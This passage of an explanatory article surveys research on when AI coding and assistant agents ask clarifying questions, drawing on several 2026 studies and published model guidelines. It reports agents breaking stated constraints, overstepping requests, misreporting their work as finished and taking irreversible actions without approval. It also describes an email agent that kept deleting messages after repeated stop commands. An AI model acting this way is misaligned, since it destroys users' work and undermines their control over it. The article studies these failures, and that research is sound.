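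Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes any code, may also affect how often it asks. The data come from one company's models, and Claude labeled the conversations, which the researchers couldn't read for privacy reasons. The study didn't test whether users' answers improved the work, so a high rate of questions on hard tasks could include many that were badly timed.

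### A second count, and the decisions users keep

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset of sessions that open-source developers chose to publish through a logging tool called Entire. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. By contrast, Anthropic had found that the agent asked more often than users interrupted.

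The two studies may have counted different things. Baumann and colleagues seem to have counted uses of a special tool for asking questions, which would miss a question at the end of an ordinary reply. Anthropic had a model judge why the agent had stopped. The developers also differ, since those in SWE-chat were early adopters of a new logging tool and worked in public. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often coding agents ask until someone applies one definition to both sets of sessions.

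SWE-chat suggests that users may want a say before an agent carries out its plan. Of the turns that users interrupted, 14.7% ended when the agent had finished a plan and was about to start on it, though that step accounts for only 0.1% of the agents' tool calls. Claude Code presents its plan for approval at this point, so some of these interruptions may be users rejecting the plan, but in either case they objected before the agent had changed any code.

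Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

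An agent could use this division as a rough guide to what to ask about. In the consultant's case, it would ask whether arriving early is worth $200 but decide for itself which booking site to search first. The guide can be wrong, though, because users may have wanted to make some of the decisions they left to the agent. The blind and low-vision people in the Morae study, for example, seldom knew that the earlier agent had made a choice for them.

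Delegation also lets mistakes build up over more actions before the user has a chance to object. Claude took about eight actions per user message when users kept control of execution, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

### What users complain about

For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for points where a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. About a quarter of the sessions came from SWE-chat and the rest from chat histories that developers had posted publicly. GPT-5.4 extracted the episodes, then checked each one against the quoted evidence and discarded nearly half, leaving 16,118. Two experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

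The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each problem occurred. An episode can appear in several rows. The last two columns separate agents that run inside a code editor from those that run in a terminal, where developers tend to hand over larger pieces of work.

| What went wrong | All | Editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent broke a constraint the developer had stated | 38 | 32 | 49 |
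| It misread what the developer wanted | 27 | 28 | 24 |
| It misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| It wrote faulty code | 18 | 23 | 8 |
| It misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12 | 13 | 9 |
| It went beyond the request | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| It ran a faulty command | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Clarifying questions would have prevented few of the constraint violations, because the developers had already stated the constraints. In 74% of these episodes, the agent failed to follow an instruction it had received.

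Some of the broken rules were about when to ask. Some agents kept requesting confirmation after developers had told them not to, while others marked tasks as done without the explicit approval developers had required. So telling an agent how often to ask won't reliably fix one that asks too much or too little. In their training experiment, Sun and colleagues got an agent to follow such instructions by penalising it for breaking them.

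Questions could have helped more when agents misread developers' intentions. In 44% of those episodes, the developer had left out something important, and the agent made a plausible but wrong guess. One agent took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, but the developer wanted separate pages to click through. Wrong guesses like this occurred in about 12% of all the episodes, or roughly 1,900. That is a reasonable first estimate of how many complaints agents could have prevented by asking for the missing information. The estimate is rough because the model's labels for causes matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

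Agents sometimes overstepped by treating a request for an explanation, or a question meant for discussion, as permission to change the code. A simpler question, such as "Do you want me to make this change?", might have prevented some of these cases.

The harm was usually small, with the developer losing only time or trust in 90.5% of episodes. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of these an agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer hadn't saved to it.

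From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. A growing share of episodes involved broken constraints or inaccurate reports, and a shrinking share involved faulty code. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than following a developer's rules, which is harder to check automatically. The newest agents in the data are more than six months old, and the mix of products changed over the period, so the trend may not have continued.

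### What logs of complaints miss

A complaint enters the log only if the user notices a problem and mentions it in the chat. The log misses cases where a developer repairs the code or throws it away without saying so. People tend to object in writing when an agent breaks a rule, but may fix a small bug themselves without comment. Broken constraints, which account for 38% of complaints, therefore probably account for a smaller share of all failures.

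Choices that users never noticed are also missing from the records. If the agent books the consultant a decent hotel near the client, but never shows a quieter one ten minutes away that the consultant would have preferred, the consultant has no reason to complain. Tang and colleagues left preferences out of their study because chat logs provide too little evidence of them, and looked only at what developers asked for and what they meant. Their figures therefore mostly don't cover how a user weighs one goal against another.

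Searching logs for user complaints misses the problems that an agent's questions prevented and the needless questions that users answered without protest. If an agent asks about pagination and then builds the right thing, the log contains no complaint to find. To learn whether agents ask too little, researchers would also have to examine the times an agent asked and got a useful answer, and the times it guessed correctly.

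SWE-chat may also miss sessions that users abandoned in frustration, because the logging tool publishes a session only when the developer saves some work from it to the project. About 16% of the sessions come from work on the logging tool's own code, and its developers are not typical users of coding agents.

### How often users change their minds

Baumann and colleagues also had a model sort sessions by how the user behaved:

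- Expert nitpickers correct details precisely while keeping the same goal.
- Vague requesters give broad instructions and leave most decisions to the agent.
- Mind changers redirect the goal partway through.
- A fourth category, "other", takes sessions that fit none of these or are too short to judge.

Nitpickers were the most common type in the first release of the data, which had almost 6,000 sessions. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept, nitpickers accounted for 47%, mind changers for about 5%, and vague requesters and "other" together for about 48%. Mind changers accounted for 10% of sessions where developers wrote more of the code themselves.

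At these rates, an agent would encounter one or two users in 20 sessions who changed their goal, and far more who kept the goal but corrected the details. Some corrections may express preferences that users formed only when they saw the result, but the log doesn't show which details they had in mind from the start.

The estimate for mind changers is uncertain. The model agreed with the experts' final labels in 69 of 100 test sessions, and two people labelling sessions separately agreed 79% of the time. Errors on that scale could easily double or halve the estimated size of a category that contains only one session in 10 or 20. The estimate also can't be checked against the 5% in Anthropic's table, because that is a share of interruptions, not sessions.

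Each session also gets a single label for its dominant pattern. A developer who mostly corrects details but drops one requirement probably counts as a nitpicker. The paper's example of a mind changer first wanted to hide a command from users and then to remove it. The consultant, who moves the trip from Tuesday to Thursday but keeps everything else, could fall into either group. So the share of sessions with at least one stale preference is probably higher than the share labelled as mind changers, though these data can't show by how much.

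### An agent that lost its instruction to wait

In the study of complaints, Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of episodes to lost context, where the agent failed to carry an earlier rule or decision forward. This figure may be too low, because a model assigned the causes from the conversation alone, and a conversation can look the same whether an instruction is no longer in the agent's input or the agent ignores it.

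A case from February 2026 has the same ambiguity. Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that manages inboxes and calendars. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Yue wrote that she had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting them anyway.

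The screenshot she posted covers about three minutes. At 6:00 pm, she asked the agent what it was doing. She then told it not to do that, told it to stop, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". Meanwhile, the agent kept running commands to find and delete old messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

Yue blamed context compaction. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to shorten the agent's history, and the agent lost the instruction. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) reported for Fortune that Yue later called it a "rookie mistake".

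The explanation is plausible, but it comes only from Yue, and she had doubts about it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that the agent later told her it remembered her instruction. That is weak evidence against her account, since a model can easily claim to remember something the question has just described. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) cautiously attributes the explanation to Yue and describes an attempt to delete emails.

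Even if compaction removed the first instruction, that doesn't explain why the agent carried on after three more messages. Those messages were recent, so a summary of older history should not have affected them. The incident therefore probably involved two failures, one in keeping the first instruction and one in responding to the user.

If Yue is right, the agent kept the task but lost the condition attached to it. One of its commands even spared the emails on a list of messages to keep. The compaction experiments showed the opposite problem, in which a summary could keep an old value alongside its replacement. A rule about asking first may be especially easy to lose, because the user states it once and it has no visible effect until the agent is ready to act.

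Testing on a small inbox couldn't have exposed the problem if the agent's history never grew long enough to need shortening. It would be safer to put the rule outside the conversation, in a permission setting that blocks deletion until the user approves it. Then, even if the rule were lost from the agent's history, the agent couldn't delete anything without approval.

### What developers tell their models to do

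In the 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The model should also reduce the harm from its errors by controlling side effects and expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents should generally fill in missing details themselves, provided they are careful about real-world effects.

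Under this guidance, an agent planning the consultant's trip would search for flights from the nearest airport without asking, since a wrong guess wastes only a search. It would have more reason to ask before buying the ticket, because a wrong guess could then waste the consultant's money. Horvitz's threshold for LookOut follows the same reasoning. But "as appropriate" is not a numerical threshold, so the model still has to estimate how much a question would bother the user.

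Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for Claude, deals more directly with the time lost waiting for replies. The version published in January 2026 tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but warns against checking in more than necessary on simple tasks. Because stopping for a reply can take a lot of time on long tasks, it says Claude should look for ways to ask someone a question while it keeps working, or to make its choices clear and easy to reverse. Claude should be most willing to pause just before an action that could be destructive.

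An agent following this advice could send the consultant the question about cost and arrival time, then compare hotels near the client while it waited. If no answer came before the fares were due to rise, it could reserve a ticket with free cancellation and say which assumption it had made. It would still wait for a reply before buying a nonrefundable ticket.

Pausing before every irreversible action might not require many interruptions. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents running on Claude, and only 0.8% were classed as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where changes are usually easy to undo. An agent that books travel or pays bills would take irreversible actions more often. Claude also classified each action without seeing how it fitted into a longer task.

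Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this slows the work without necessarily making it safer. Wu and colleagues' survey supports that argument, since some developers in it often approved actions without looking closely. A user is more likely to look closely at a request to approve a purchase when approval requests are rare.

Models don't always follow the rules their companies publish for them. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but the best Claude model in AppWorld-UL failed many of the tasks that called for confirmation, though some of those failures had other causes. A purchase screen that the agent can't get past without the user's approval would protect the consultant even when the model doesn't ask. If the screen also showed the flight date, the consultant would have a chance to say that the meeting had moved to Thursday.
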